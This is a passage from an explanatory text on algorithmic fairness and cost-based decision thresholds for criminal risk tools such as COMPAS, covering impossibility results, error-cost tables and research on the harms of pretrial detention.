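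The results also leave open which measure should be unequal. A court can have equal error rates if it accepts unequal predictive values, or the reverse. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend either choice. Penn and Patty (2026) argue in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that the statistical definitions cannot settle the matter because they do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm a mistake does. They compare relying on them for this choice to asking a statistician which of two types of error is worse.

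The conflict rules out equality on all the measures at once, but it does not justify every disparity. A particular tool may have larger gaps than the groups' base rates require, either because it predicts poorly or because of where someone set the cut-off.

Adding more measures does not resolve the conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three broad conditions across groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the same reoffending rate at each score. They also prove that, in the worst case, a tool can pass any finite list of fairness tests while some other difference between the groups remains. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the two best tests was too small to measure, but those were statistical tests fitted to the data, not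 familiar measures such as the false positive rate.

### Approximate and partial solutions

A court might accept small gaps rather than require exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How close they must be depends on the size of the gaps allowed.

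In the earlier example, equal PPVs and equal false negative rates left a 17-point gap between the groups' false positive rates. That gap would shrink to 6 points if the group with the higher base rate had a PPV of 65% and a false negative rate of 40%, each five points above the other group's. Its false positive rate would then be 34%. The groups would differ moderately on all three measures instead of greatly on one, provided the score was accurate enough to reach those figures. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Bell and colleagues (2023) studied 18 real datasets and found that the trade-off in practice is often smaller than the impossibility results suggest.

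Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy matters here. Their equation applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

(weighted gaps in calibration) + (weighted gaps in balance) = (mean squared error) × (difference in group share)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is the difference between a group's share of reoffenders and its share of non-reoffenders. Among black and white defendants in Broward County, black defendants made up 66% of reoffenders and 55% of non-reoffenders. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A more accurate score reduces this total, while a change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness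 from one measure to another.

In a version of the equation for labels, applied to ProPublica's counts at a cut-off of 5, racial differences in error rates make up about 56% of the total, and racial differences in re-arrest rates within each label make up about 44%. COMPAS was therefore some way from the extreme in which each label has the same re-arrest rate for both races and all the inequality is in the error rates. The percentages do not measure harm, because the weights depend on how many people of each race are in each part of the table. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a small total does not prove that a tool treats groups alike.

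Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation by training their own models on the COMPAS data. As they gave the models more information, error and total unfairness both fell. Established methods for making predictions fairer tended to reduce one gap by enlarging another, and often increased total unfairness because they made predictions less accurate.

FAIM, a method from Zehlike and colleagues, lets the user choose a compromise between Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions. It first calculates an adjusted set of scores for each condition. The user assigns each condition a weight, and the weights add up to 1. FAIM then calculates a distribution of scores that lies between the three adjusted sets, closer to those with more weight, and moves each person's original score to its place in the new distribution.

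In a simulation with 100,000 people, the original scores greatly overrated one group and underrated the other. With equal weights, FAIM cut the first group's false positive rate from 87% to 56% and the second group's false negative rate from 99% to 45%. Overall accuracy rose from 85% to 88%. Much of this improvement came from correcting badly distorted scores, so it does not test the trade-off. The two groups' false positive rates still differed widely, at 56% and 6%.

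FAIM changed very little when applied to COMPAS. Only some people with scores of 4 or 5 moved across the cut-off, and Zehlike and colleagues recommended abandoning COMPAS because its predictions were so poor. Part of their criticism is unfair, because they expected at least 90% accuracy at scores of 1 and 10, as though each decile were a probability, but the deciles only rank people. Their observation that middle scores are of little use for predicting who will reoffend does not depend on that assumption.

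Other researchers keep some conditions and give up the rest. Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a calibrated score can also satisfy a relaxed version of equality for one error rate, but not for both, and that satisfying it amounts to randomising some predictions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibrated scores and equal error rates for the labels made from them. This is possible in some cases because calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. However, Chouldechova's identity implies that these labels will normally have unequal predictive values.

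Penn and Patty treat base rates as changeable. In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule by weighing the burden of obeying against the reward for a favourable decision. An institution first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the rewards and penalties until the same share of each group complies. Base rates are then equal and the conflict disappears. But if obeying is more burdensome throughout one group, the institution must attach different consequences to the same decision for different groups. In a criminal court, that could mean different penalties for black and white defendants with the same label.

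The model also fits COMPAS poorly. Penn and Patty assume that people act first and the institution then classifies what they did, as in a tax audit, but COMPAS scores defendants before the behaviour it is meant to predict.

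## How the costs of errors fix a cut-off

The conflict between fairness measures exists at almost any cut-off, so it does little to help a court choose one. To choose, the court needs to know how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive. With that ratio and a reliable estimate of each person's chance of reoffending, the court can calculate the best cut-off.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a false positive costs 1 unit, a false negative costs r units and a correct label costs nothing. Take a person whose chance of reoffending is q. If the court flags this person, there is a 1 − q chance that the flag is a mistake, so the expected cost is 1 − q. If the court doesn't flag them, there is a chance q of a mistake that costs r, so the expected cost is qr. Flagging is cheaper when

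1 − q < qr, which rearranges to q > 1/(1 + r)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If r is 3, the threshold is 25%. For someone with a 30% chance of reoffending, flagging has an expected cost of 0.7 and not flagging has an expected cost of 0.9, so the court should flag them even though they will probably not reoffend. The computer scientist Charles Elkan gives a commercial example of the same logic in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), where a bank can sensibly refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

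| Cost ratio r | Meaning | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One false positive is as bad as ten false negatives | 91% |
| 1 | The two errors are equally bad | 50% |
| 2.6 | One false negative is as bad as 2.6 false positives | 28% |
| 10 | One false negative is as bad as ten false positives | 9% |
| 15 | One false negative is as bad as fifteen false positives | 6% |

The threshold falls quickly at first and then slowly as r rises. It drops by 22 percentage points between r = 1 and r = 2.6, but by only 3 between r = 10 and r = 15.

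The base rate and the tool's accuracy affect how many people are above the threshold and how many errors result, but not where the threshold is, because neither appears in the formula.

### When correct decisions also have costs

Correct labels are rarely free. Jailing someone who would have reoffended still costs money and still takes away that person's liberty. Elkan's general rule therefore has four costs, one for each cell of the table of outcomes. Writing FP, FN, TP and TN for the cost of one case of each kind, the court should flag a person when

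q > (FP − TN) / [(FP − TN) + (FN − TP)]

FP − TN is the extra cost of flagging someone who will not reoffend, compared with leaving them alone. FN − TP is the extra cost of failing to flag someone who will. The cost ratio r is the second difference divided by the first, so the threshold is again 1/(1 + r). Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If flagging someone who will not reoffend cost no more than leaving them alone, flagging everyone would minimize cost and no risk score would be needed.

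People can easily get the four costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan gives the example of a cost table that came with a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and zero to the two correct decisions. The cost of 1 is a profit that the bank failed to make. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal.

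The mistake distorts the bank's total costs, and Elkan shows that it makes the difference between two sets of customers 6 units instead of 8. But it does not change which applicants the bank should refuse. With consistent accounting, lending to a good customer costs −1, refusing anyone costs 0 and lending to a defaulter costs 5, which gives a threshold of 1/6. The faulty table gives the same threshold, because the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each type of applicant.

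### The cost of detention in units of crime

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, approach the same problem from a policymaker's point of view. They count the violent crimes prevented by detention as its benefit and subtract a constant, c, for each person detained. The constant is the cost of one detention measured in violent crimes prevented, so if c is 0.2, one detention is a fifth as bad as one violent crime.

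Detaining a person whose chance of violent reoffending is q prevents q crimes on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile when q is greater than c, which makes c the threshold probability. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could have used the relative costs of false positives and false negatives instead, but thought c better described the choice policymakers face.

If a crime costs 1 and a detention costs c, then c can be converted into r. A false positive is an unnecessary detention, so it costs c. A false negative allows a crime but saves the cost of the detention that would have prevented it, so its net cost is 1 − c. The ratio of the second cost to the first is r = (1 − c)/c, which gives c = 1/(1 + r).

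If a judge thinks that a violent crime is five times as bad as a detention, r is 5 − 1 = 4, because detaining the right person still involves a detention. The threshold is then 20%. It is easy to forget the subtraction and set r at 5, which gives a threshold of 17%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting, with costs of c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative, and traces it to work by Angstrom in 1922.

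A court that never states a value for c may still be using one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for a population whose risks are spread continuously between 0 and 1, each value of c corresponds to exactly one share of people detained. If a jail has room for 30% of defendants and holds the riskiest 30%, the least risky person detained has a chance of reoffending equal to c. Building more cells and filling them lowers c, even if nobody's view of how bad detention is has changed.

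### What COMPAS is worth at different cost ratios

The counts for all 7,214 Broward County defendants show when using COMPAS would give a lower total cost of errors than ignoring it. ProPublica's cut-off of 5 produced 1,282 false positives and 1,216 false negatives. If each false positive has a cost of 1 and each false negative a cost of r, the total is 1,282 + 1,216r.

If missing a reoffender costs r times as much as wrongly flagging someone, flagging nobody would have cost 3,251r. Using the cut-off has a lower total cost if 1,282 is less than 2,035r, so r must be greater than about 0.63. Below that value, the harm of wrongly flagging 1,282 people outweighs the benefit of correctly flagging 2,035 reoffenders.

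At the other extreme, flagging everyone would have produced 3,963 false positives and no false negatives. The cut-off spares 2,681 of those people but misses 1,216 reoffenders, so it is better than flagging everyone only if 1,216r is less than 2,681, or r is below about 2.2.

These limits depend on the base rate, which the follow-up error in ProPublica's data inflated. With Barenstein's corrected figures, the limits rise to about 0.9 and 3.2.

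The violence scale is useful only at a much higher cost ratio. It produced about four false positives for every true positive, so acting on its labels is better than flagging nobody only if missing a violent reoffender is more than four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

### The cheapest cut-off

A cut-off of 5 has a lower total cost than the two extremes, but another score might have a lower one still. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a chapter of Elements of Data Science, recalculates the error rates for all defendants at several cut-offs. The table converts those rates into numbers of people and adds up the cost of the errors, counting each false positive as one unit. The counts for cut-offs 2 to 4 come from rounded percentages, so they could be off by one or two.

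| Lowest score flagged | False positives | False negatives | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 3 | Cost at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone) | 3,963 | 0 | 3,963 | 3,963 | **3,963** |
| 2 | 2,831 | 308 | 3,139 | **3,755** | 5,911 |
| 3 | 2,183 | 601 | 2,784 | 3,986 | 8,193 |
| 4 | 1,716 | 881 | 2,597 | 4,359 | 10,526 |
| 5 | 1,282 | 1,216 | **2,498** | 4,930 | 13,442 |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 3,251 | 3,251 | 9,753 | 32,510 |

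If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive (r = 3), flagging everyone except those with the lowest score minimizes the total cost of errors. If it is ten times as bad (r = 10), the best policy is to flag everyone, so the COMPAS score has no effect on the decision. Even people who scored 1 had a 21% chance of a new arrest, well above the 9% threshold for flagging at r = 10.

At r = 1, the best cut-off in the table is 5, but 6 is about as good. The chapter's figures imply that about 56% of black defendants who scored 6 had a new arrest, compared with about 48% of those who scored 5, which is just below the threshold of 50%. Moving the cut-off from 5 to 6 would have reduced errors among black defendants by only about 15, out of more than 1,300. White and black defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, so the result for all defendants should be similar.

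The same calculation works for each score separately. A court should flag people with a given score if their reoffending rate is above 1/(1 + r), or equivalently if r is greater than the number of non-reoffenders with that score divided by the number of reoffenders. Elements of Data Science gives the number of defendants at each score.

| Score | Defendants | Share with a new arrest | Flagging them is cheaper if r is above |
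|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 21% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 941 | 31% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 747 | about 37.5% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 769 | about 43.5% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 681 | about 48% (black defendants) | 1.1 |

ProPublica's cut-off of 5 therefore has the lowest error cost only when r is between about 1.1 and 1.3, though it has a lower cost than either extreme when r is between 0.63 and 2.2.

Correcting the data changes these figures too. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a predicted probability when the base rate changes but the makeup of each group, reoffenders and non-reoffenders, stays the same. If the 998 surplus reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders, the reoffending rate at a score of 1 drops from 21% to 16%, and flagging everyone is best only when r is above about 5.3. The best cut-off moves from 2 to 3 at r = 3, and to about 7 at r = 1. At r = 10, flagging everyone is still best.

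### Marginal and average trade-offs

With a cut-off of 2, COMPAS produces 2,831 false positives and 308 false negatives, or about nine false positives for every false negative. This cut-off minimizes the total harm from errors whenever r, the harm of a false negative relative to that of a false positive, is between 2.2 and 3.7. Someone who chooses it therefore need not think a false negative is nine times as bad.

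The ratio of nine to one is an average over everyone the tool misclassified, including people far from the cut-off, but a small change in the cut-off affects only the people close to it. Lowering it from 2 to 1 would flag another 1,440 people, of whom 1,132 had no new arrest and 308 did. The court therefore has to decide whether catching each additional reoffender justifies wrongly flagging 3.7 more people.

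The average can be misleading. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants and flag anyone with at least a 25% chance of reoffending. Both are then using a cost ratio of 3, which means they treat a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 lower-risk defendants | 5% chance each | 20% chance each |
| 200 higher-risk defendants | 30% chance each | 90% chance each |
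| Expected false positives | 140 | 20 |
| Expected false negatives | 40 | 160 |

County A produces 3.5 false positives for every false negative, and County B produces eight false negatives for every false positive. Both counties apply the same standard, and their ratios differ only because their defendants have different risks. An observer who saw only the error counts might wrongly conclude that County A was harsh and County B lenient.

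Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that detention rates and false positive rates depend on the average risk of people above the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold is identical. Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. In a simulation of two groups with equal average risk, the group with more people at very high risk had a higher false positive rate under a single threshold. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not prove that a court used different thresholds, though whether it should use the same one for every group is a separate question.

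COMPAS scores come in ten steps, so the marginal calculation gives a range of cost ratios for a cut-off rather than one exact value. The calculation also assumes that whoever chose the cut-off was trying to minimise cost. Northpointe drew the line between Low and Medium by ranking people against a norm group, so the 1.1 to 1.3 range for Broward County describes the consequences of that line and is not evidence of the company's values.

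### What the rule assumes

The threshold rule requires a defendant's probability of reoffending, but a COMPAS decile is only a rank. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions with different costs and benefits, makes the general point that a cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. Even if black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whoever applies the threshold still needs to know that rate.

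The re-arrest rate at a given score varies from place to place. In New York's probation data, 9.1% of people who scored 1 were re-arrested, compared with 21% in Broward County. At a cost ratio of r = 3, the threshold of 25% lies between New York's average rates for Low (17%) and Medium (33%), so a cut-off near 5 could be sensible there. In Broward County, the cut-off with the lowest total cost of errors at the same ratio is 2, or 3 on the corrected data. A court that copies another court's cut-off may therefore adopt a different cost ratio without knowing it.

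One remedy is to skip the formula, try every possible cut-off on local records, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this "thresholding", and the cost table for COMPAS above is an example. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), which tried to identify malicious edits, found that a cut-off chosen this way cost less than the theoretical one. The cost ratio was unknown there too, so the study tried treating a wrongly flagged edit as anywhere from 1 to 50 times as costly as a missed one. The corresponding cut-offs run from 50% to 98%.

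The COMPAS calculation also treats everyone flagged as detained and everyone else as released. Judges' departures from the labels do not necessarily change the best threshold. If a judge detained only half of the people flagged, chosen without regard to whether they would reoffend, flagging would do half as much good and half as much harm, so the best threshold would stay the same. But if judges were good at spotting and releasing false positives, flagging would do less harm to people who would not reoffend, and a lower threshold would make sense.

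The scores predict arrest within two years, but a defendant may be in jail awaiting trial for only a few weeks. Detention can prevent only the offences that would have happened during those weeks, so comparing a two-year risk with the threshold exaggerates the benefit of detention.

Finally, using a single r means assigning the same cost to every offence and the same cost to every detention. Under ProPublica's definition of reoffending, a new arrest for a misdemeanour counts as much as one for robbery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar assumption about violent crimes and about detention, although they say that relaxing it would not significantly affect their formal results. A court could calculate a separate threshold for each defendant from the harm of the feared offence and the harm that jail would do to the defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used one value because individual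 costs are often hard to estimate. Their measure also leaves out the long-term and systemic effects of detention.

### Accuracy as a choice of equal costs

Accuracy, the share of all labels that turn out to be correct, looks like a way to avoid putting a price on errors. With ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS was correct for 4,716 of the 7,214 defendants, or 65%. But accuracy subtracts the same amount for each error of either kind:

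accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) / (all defendants)

The cut-off with the highest accuracy is therefore the one with the lowest cost at r = 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues express this in terms of c: when c is one half, accuracy equals 1 minus twice the average cost per person. They count a cost for every detention, so this value of c makes a detention half as bad as the crime it would prevent. They observe that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which conflicts with most legal and ethical frameworks.

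Counting both kinds of error equally can make a risk tool pointless when the outcome is rare. Of the 4,020 defendants in ProPublica's analysis of violent reoffending, 652 were arrested for a new violent crime. Labelling everyone low risk would have been correct for 84% of them. A tool could improve on that only by finding people who were more likely than not to be arrested for a violent crime, and most of the people COMPAS flagged for violence were not arrested for one.

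Accuracy is still a very common measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them, including FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where it appeared in more than half of the papers reviewed. A researcher can report accuracy without believing that the errors are equally bad, but using accuracy to choose a model or a cut-off treats them as if they were.

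Developers can also build a cost ratio into a model before anyone sees a score, by changing the mix of people in the training data. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so use a 50% threshold by default. To make such a method act on a cost ratio of r, a developer would multiply the number of non-reoffenders by 1/r. If a false negative counts as three times as bad as a false positive, r is 3 and the developer would keep a third of the non-reoffenders. Elkan advises against this for the common methods he examined, because it has little effect on what they learn. He recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold set by the cost ratio to the resulting probabilities. This also leaves the cost ratio visible to anyone who wants to dispute it.

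Some measures don't use a fixed cut-off, but they still give weight to particular costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues build on a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that the AUC of a calibrated score amounts to an average over many thresholds, weighted by how often the tool gives each score. The distribution of the tool's scores therefore determines how much each cost ratio counts. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predictions, instead gives equal weight to every value of c from 0 to 1, including values that no court would consider.

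Flores, Schiff and colleagues propose averaging only over the range of r that decision-makers find plausible. This helps people compare tools when they cannot agree on a single r, but a court still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose its judges agree only that r is between 2 and 5. On ProPublica's uncorrected data, the policy with the lowest weighted total of errors is to flag scores of 3 and above at the bottom of that range, scores of 2 and above in the middle, and every defendant at the top.

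## What each error costs, and who bears it

Judges who agree that r is between 2 and 5 still need grounds for that range. They need to know how jail affects people who would have stayed out of trouble, and what happens to the victims of people the court should have held. Researchers know a fair amount about the effects of jail but much less about how to compare those effects with the harm of a crime. Existing cost ratios range from 0.1 to more than 15.

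### What jail does to defendants

Judges try to detain riskier defendants, so comparing detained defendants with released ones cannot show what jail does. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the rotas of bail judges instead. Six bail judges rotated through every shift in Philadelphia, and about 60 took turns at weekends in Miami-Dade, so which judge a defendant faced was close to chance. Because some judges detained people more readily than others, the economists could estimate the effect of detention by comparing defendants who faced a strict judge with those who faced a lenient one. They linked more than 420,000 defendants to court and tax records.

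| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Pleaded guilty | +10.8 |
| Missed a court date | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ended | −18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12.1 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |

The conviction figures imply that courts convicted about 58% of detained defendants, and would have convicted about 44% of the same people if they had been free. Most of the difference comes from guilty pleas. A person who has spent weeks in jail can often plead guilty, receive a sentence of time served and go home. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, warn that innocent people charged with minor offences may plead guilty for this reason.

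Other studies also find that detention raises the chance of conviction, but their estimates differ in size. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, used the same kind of comparison on 331,615 Philadelphia cases and found an increase of 6.6 percentage points. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) reports an average increase of 102% in the odds of conviction, which is not the same as a 102% increase in the chance of conviction. A rise of 14 percentage points, from 44% to 58%, is a 76% increase in the odds.

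The evidence on financial losses is weaker. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, estimate that detention costs a person about $29,000 over a working life in lost pay, unemployment insurance and tax credits. Most of this comes from a loss of $948 a year in earnings, which has a standard error of $1,128, so the data are compatible with no loss. The effect on employment falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lifetime total also assumes that a loss measured three to four years after arrest stays the same for the rest of a person's working life. The detained group consists of people held for at least three days, although Dobbie and Yang attribute the loss to "just three days" in jail.

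Detention probably harms families too, since more than half of the people in jail before trial have children under 18. Dobbie and Yang found that when a county's detention rate rose by 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2009, its poverty rate tended to rise by an extra 1.4 points. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and counties that detain more people may differ in many other ways.

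The estimates from bail rotas all describe defendants about whom judges disagree. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021), a review of this research, reports that this group is only about 13% of defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, and that most of them faced misdemeanour or non-violent charges. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain. This matters less for choosing a cut-off, because moving a cut-off only changes what happens to people near it. A bigger problem is that the estimates mix people who would have offended with people who would not, and only the latter are false positives.

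### When detention causes later crime

Jail prevents some crimes while people are held and may cause others after they are released. In Philadelphia and Miami, Dobbie and colleagues found that these effects roughly cancelled out, with no detectable overall change in new arrests within two years. They suspect that people who lost their jobs became more likely to offend. According to a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, theory alone cannot predict the direction of such after-effects, because being locked up might either rehabilitate people or harden them.

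If detention raises later crime, a false positive harms the public as well as the defendant. To include this harm in the threshold rule, suppose that each detention causes h later crimes on average, in addition to its cost of c. Detaining someone whose chance of offending is q then prevents q crimes at a cost of c + h, so the threshold rises from c to c + h. If c is 0.2 and h is 0.12, the threshold rises from 20% to 32%, and r falls from 4 to about 2.1. Setting h to 0.12 uses the 12-point rise in later arrests and assumes that each of those arrests is as serious as the crime that detention would prevent.

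Dobbie and colleagues added up the costs of jail, of finding people who miss court, of crimes before and after trial, and of lost work. They estimated the net cost of detaining one of these borderline defendants at $55,143 to $99,124. If that is right, judges in the two counties were detaining people whose risk was too low to justify it. The estimate omits the loss of freedom itself, which would raise the net cost, and any general deterrent effect on people who were never arrested, which would lower it. According to the Open Philanthropy review, though, deterrence probably does little under current American policy.

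A programme in Kentucky automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A false negative in this group therefore usually meant a missed hearing.

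Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, written for the Prison Policy Initiative, a campaign group, goes further and argues that jail worsens both court attendance and crime from the first day. The Kentucky and Philadelphia–Miami studies contradict the claim about attendance, since in both, more people missed court when they were free.

### Putting a price on a missed offence

The harm from a false negative depends on what the person goes on to do, so no single cost estimate fits every case. Among felony defendants released in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 16% were arrested again within a year, and Dobbie and Yang report that about half of those arrests were for misdemeanours. Another 17% missed a court date, but only 3% had not returned to court after a year.

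Most of the commonly used prices for crimes come from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for less crime. Suppose a town has 10,000 households and 50 robberies a year, and the average household would pay $40 to cut robberies by 10%. Together, the households would pay $400,000 to prevent five robberies, or $80,000 per robbery.

The same survey in a poorer town would give a lower price for an identical robbery. The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* objects to dollar values because a dollar means different things to rich and poor people. Wealth also distorts estimates of the cost of detention. Detained defendants in Philadelphia and Miami had an average income of $4,524 in the year before arrest, so a method that counts lost wages will produce a low cost for jailing them.

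### Measuring crimes in days of jail

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the law professors Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare the harms of detention and crime directly, without putting a dollar value on either. Their survey asked, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a burglary. Respondents had to imagine themselves as both the detainee and the victim. Stevenson and Mayson adapted this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

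The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On these figures, detention is worthwhile only if the chance of the crime exceeds the number of days detained divided by the number of jail days considered as bad as the crime. The table applies this rule, assuming that every day in jail is equally bad.

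| Time in jail | To prevent a burglary | To prevent a robbery | To prevent an aggravated assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | never | 100% | 10% |
| 30 days | never | never | 100% |

Each percentage is the chance that the person would commit the crime during those particular days. Converted into cost ratios, the answers for one day in jail give an r of 0 for burglary, 2 for robbery and 29 for aggravated assault. The same survey answers can therefore support very different values of r, depending on the predicted crime and the length of the detention.

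A high r for assault doesn't mean that courts should detain many people. Stevenson and Mayson cite a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk group were arrested for a new violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence. If that offence were an aggravated assault, the detentions would do forty times as much harm as they prevented.

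Some offences don't lead to a new arrest, but counting them is unlikely to justify detention. Even if only one violent offence in five led to an arrest, the court would have to detain eight people for a month to prevent one offence. Some violent crimes are much worse than an aggravated assault. The survey also leaves out public fear and the cost to taxpayers, though Stevenson and Mayson point out that both crime and jail have effects of these kinds.

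According to the online magazine Inquest, answers did not differ for respondents who had been in jail, who had been victims of crime, or both, although people who have never been to jail might be expected to exaggerate how bad it is. Bambauer and Roth (2021) had used a similar survey to ask when a prison sentence is out of proportion to the crime, and their first results suggested that some crimes routinely lead to sentences far more harmful than the crimes themselves. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a median does not show how much people disagree.

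Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts detain so many people because they give less weight to a detainee's suffering than to a victim's. On the survey's figures, jailing the highest-risk COMPAS group for a month to prevent assaults would make sense only if a detainee's month in jail counted for a fortieth of its full weight. This discount could be defended on the grounds that courts subtract time in jail from any later sentence, but that doesn't help people who are never sentenced, and Dobbie and Yang report that more than 40% of the people detained in Philadelphia and Miami were not convicted. The intuition that suspects have partly forfeited their claim to concern is harder to dismiss. Stevenson and Mayson think it conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but admit that it can seem unjust to give a suspect's welfare the same weight as that of someone the suspect has credibly threatened.

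### The range from 2.6 to 15

Chouldechova writes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that risk tools are of interest where false negatives cost more than false positives, with estimates of the relative cost "ranging from 2.6 to upwards of 15". She uses this range to answer critics who thought ProPublica should have counted only High scores as high risk. A cut-off that high misses most reoffenders, so it makes little sense if missing them is the worse error.

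The paper does not explain where the numbers came from, but it cites two publications from 2013. One is an article by Nancy Ritter in the National Institute of Justice Journal about a new tool for predicting reoffending in Philadelphia, and the other is a technical report by the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing on the validation of a risk scale. Both concern particular tools in one state, and neither is about measuring the harm of jail or crime. It is safer to treat the figures as ratios that suited those tools than as estimates for defendants awaiting trial in Florida.

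In Broward County, using the range would also mean that COMPAS scores made very little difference to who was flagged. On ProPublica's uncorrected counts, every ratio in the range would require flagging either all defendants or all but those who scored 1. Someone who accepts the range should therefore object to both ProPublica's cut-off of 5 and the higher one its critics preferred.

### Blackstone's ratio

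By contrast, the best-known ratio of errors in the law gives more weight to false positives. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, r is 0.1, and a jury should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 91%. With the same threshold, a court could flag almost no one based on COMPAS, because even in the top decile of New York's probation data, only 64% of people had a new arrest.

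There are good reasons to use a higher ratio for predictions than for verdicts. When a jury acquits a guilty person, a conviction would not have undone the crime, but when a court releases someone who then commits an assault, detention would have spared the victim. The difference is one of degree, because a guilty person who goes free may also offend again. Wrongful detention is also usually less severe than wrongful conviction for a serious crime, which can bring years in prison and lasting disgrace.

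Other differences favour the defendant. The ten people who go free in Blackstone's maxim are guilty, but nobody has yet committed the crime that a risk score predicts, so even the true positives a court detains are innocent of it. And if detention pushes innocent people into guilty pleas, a false positive can lead to the kind of wrongful conviction that Blackstone wanted to avoid.

American courts do not apply Blackstone's ratio to pretrial detention. The Supreme Court treats pretrial detention as regulation rather than punishment, and allows it when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson note that the doctrine does not specify how to weigh these interests. The ratio therefore has no special authority over predictions, although the reluctance to harm innocent people behind it still applies.

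### What the label triggers

In some settings, a high-risk label can bring help rather than jail. The federal probation system's Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for example, supports efforts to reduce reoffending. Chouldechova excludes such uses from her analysis of harm because people labelled high risk may benefit. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, mentions mentoring and job preparation as help that could be useful even to people unlikely to be arrested again. Offering them this help does little harm if they can refuse it, though it may waste money, but compulsory help that restricts people's lives is closer to a punishment.

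A less harmful false positive raises r and lowers the threshold, but the threshold also depends on how well the intervention works. Jail prevents nearly all offences in the community while it lasts, whereas a mentoring scheme might prevent one in ten. If the scheme costs $500 a person and the predicted offence costs $50,000, it is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 10% chance of offending, because 500 ÷ (0.1 × 50,000) is 0.1. If it prevents only one offence in a hundred, it is not worthwhile for anyone.

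Some help, such as text-message reminders of court dates, is cheap enough that a court can give it to everyone without using a risk score. Dobbie and Yang describe research in which such reminders greatly reduced the number of people who missed court. A false positive here means that someone who would have come anyway receives one unnecessary message.

The same score can need different cut-offs for different decisions. A score of 5 might be enough to justify a reminder or an offer of job training, but nowhere near enough to justify a night in jail. An agency that sends one label to jail staff, probation officers and social workers is giving false positives and false negatives the same relative weight in decisions with very different consequences.

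### Who pays, and who notices

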